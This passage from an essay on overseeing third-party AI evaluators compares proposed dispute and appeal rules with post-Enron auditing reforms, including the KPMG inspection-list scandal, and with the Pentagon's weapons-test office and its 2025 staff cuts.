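Brundage and colleagues propose that the company be allowed to correct factual errors and comment on the draft, that its objections be recorded, and that any unresolved disputes go to arbitration. Charnock and colleagues propose taking a serious dispute first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to the government. They doubt that companies will agree to involve the government while evaluation is voluntary.

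Kalkar and colleagues separate two kinds of dispute. If a company refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the company rejected a finding, a second panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work would review it, and any remaining disagreement would stay on the record. The finding would still only be evidence for regulators, courts and customers, who would decide what to do about it, and the evaluator could not block a release.

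A second panel is a good idea, but companies will mostly appeal against findings they dislike. Suppose evaluators judge 100 models, 20 of which have crossed a threshold. If the evaluators are wrong one time in ten in either direction, they miss two of the 20 and wrongly flag eight of the other 80. The companies appeal against all 26 unfavourable findings. A panel that never makes a mistake clears the eight, but the two misses stand because nobody appeals against them. Anthropic's survey had the same flaw, because the company questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk.

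Under the same plan, the oversight body would also re-examine a random sample of evaluations. If it picked one in ten, it would have an 81% chance of overlooking both misses. It would do better by concentrating on favourable findings about the most capable models, and the plan includes extra checks where the consequences are serious.

### Financial auditing after Enron

American financial auditors already have rules for disagreement. An auditor who thinks a company's accounts are materially wrong can issue an adverse opinion, and one who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally won't accept annual accounts with either. A listed company can still dismiss an auditor who disagrees with it, but whenever its auditor changes, it must disclose any important disagreements from the previous two years. The departing auditor then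 writes a letter saying whether that disclosure is correct.

Congress tightened the rules on auditor independence after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing the company and about $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts put more than the audit fee at risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also makes independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, responsible for hiring the auditor.

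The Act makes the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. This is a sensible answer to the objection that rotation loses knowledge. An evaluator such as METR could similarly replace the head of an embedded team while keeping some of its members.

The companies still pay their auditors, so Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors' work. But the accounting firm KPMG hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed some of those audits again to improve the paperwork. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. Inspectors can learn little about a firm's other audits from a sample the firm knew about in advance, just as evaluators can learn little from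 testing a model that has already seen the questions.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI. KPMG's case suggests that the board's inspectors would need a waiting period before joining an evaluator, and that an evaluator's staff would need one before joining a developer.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon has longer experience evaluating expensive technology that powerful people want to use. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) because the armed services were largely judging the weapons they themselves wanted to buy. The services still run the tests, but the director approves the test plans for major weapons, watches the tests, and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. The president appoints the director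 and the Senate confirms the choice. By law, the director reports to the secretary without going through any official in charge of buying weapons.

A major weapon can't normally go into full production until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has reported on it. But the Pentagon can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable, and it can buy many weapons before the report by calling the production "low-rate". Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters to the United States and its allies by the time the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024. An AI company could weaken a rule about full release in the same way, by calling a very large release "limited".

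In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The director kept the same legal powers but had about half as many people to read test plans and check results.

Congress had protected what the director could say but left the size of the staff largely to the secretary, whose department buys the weapons. An AI evaluator that depends on a government budget or a developer's goodwill could be weakened in the same way. The accounting board is better protected because the law entitles it to fees from the companies whose auditors it inspects, though the SEC must still approve its budget.
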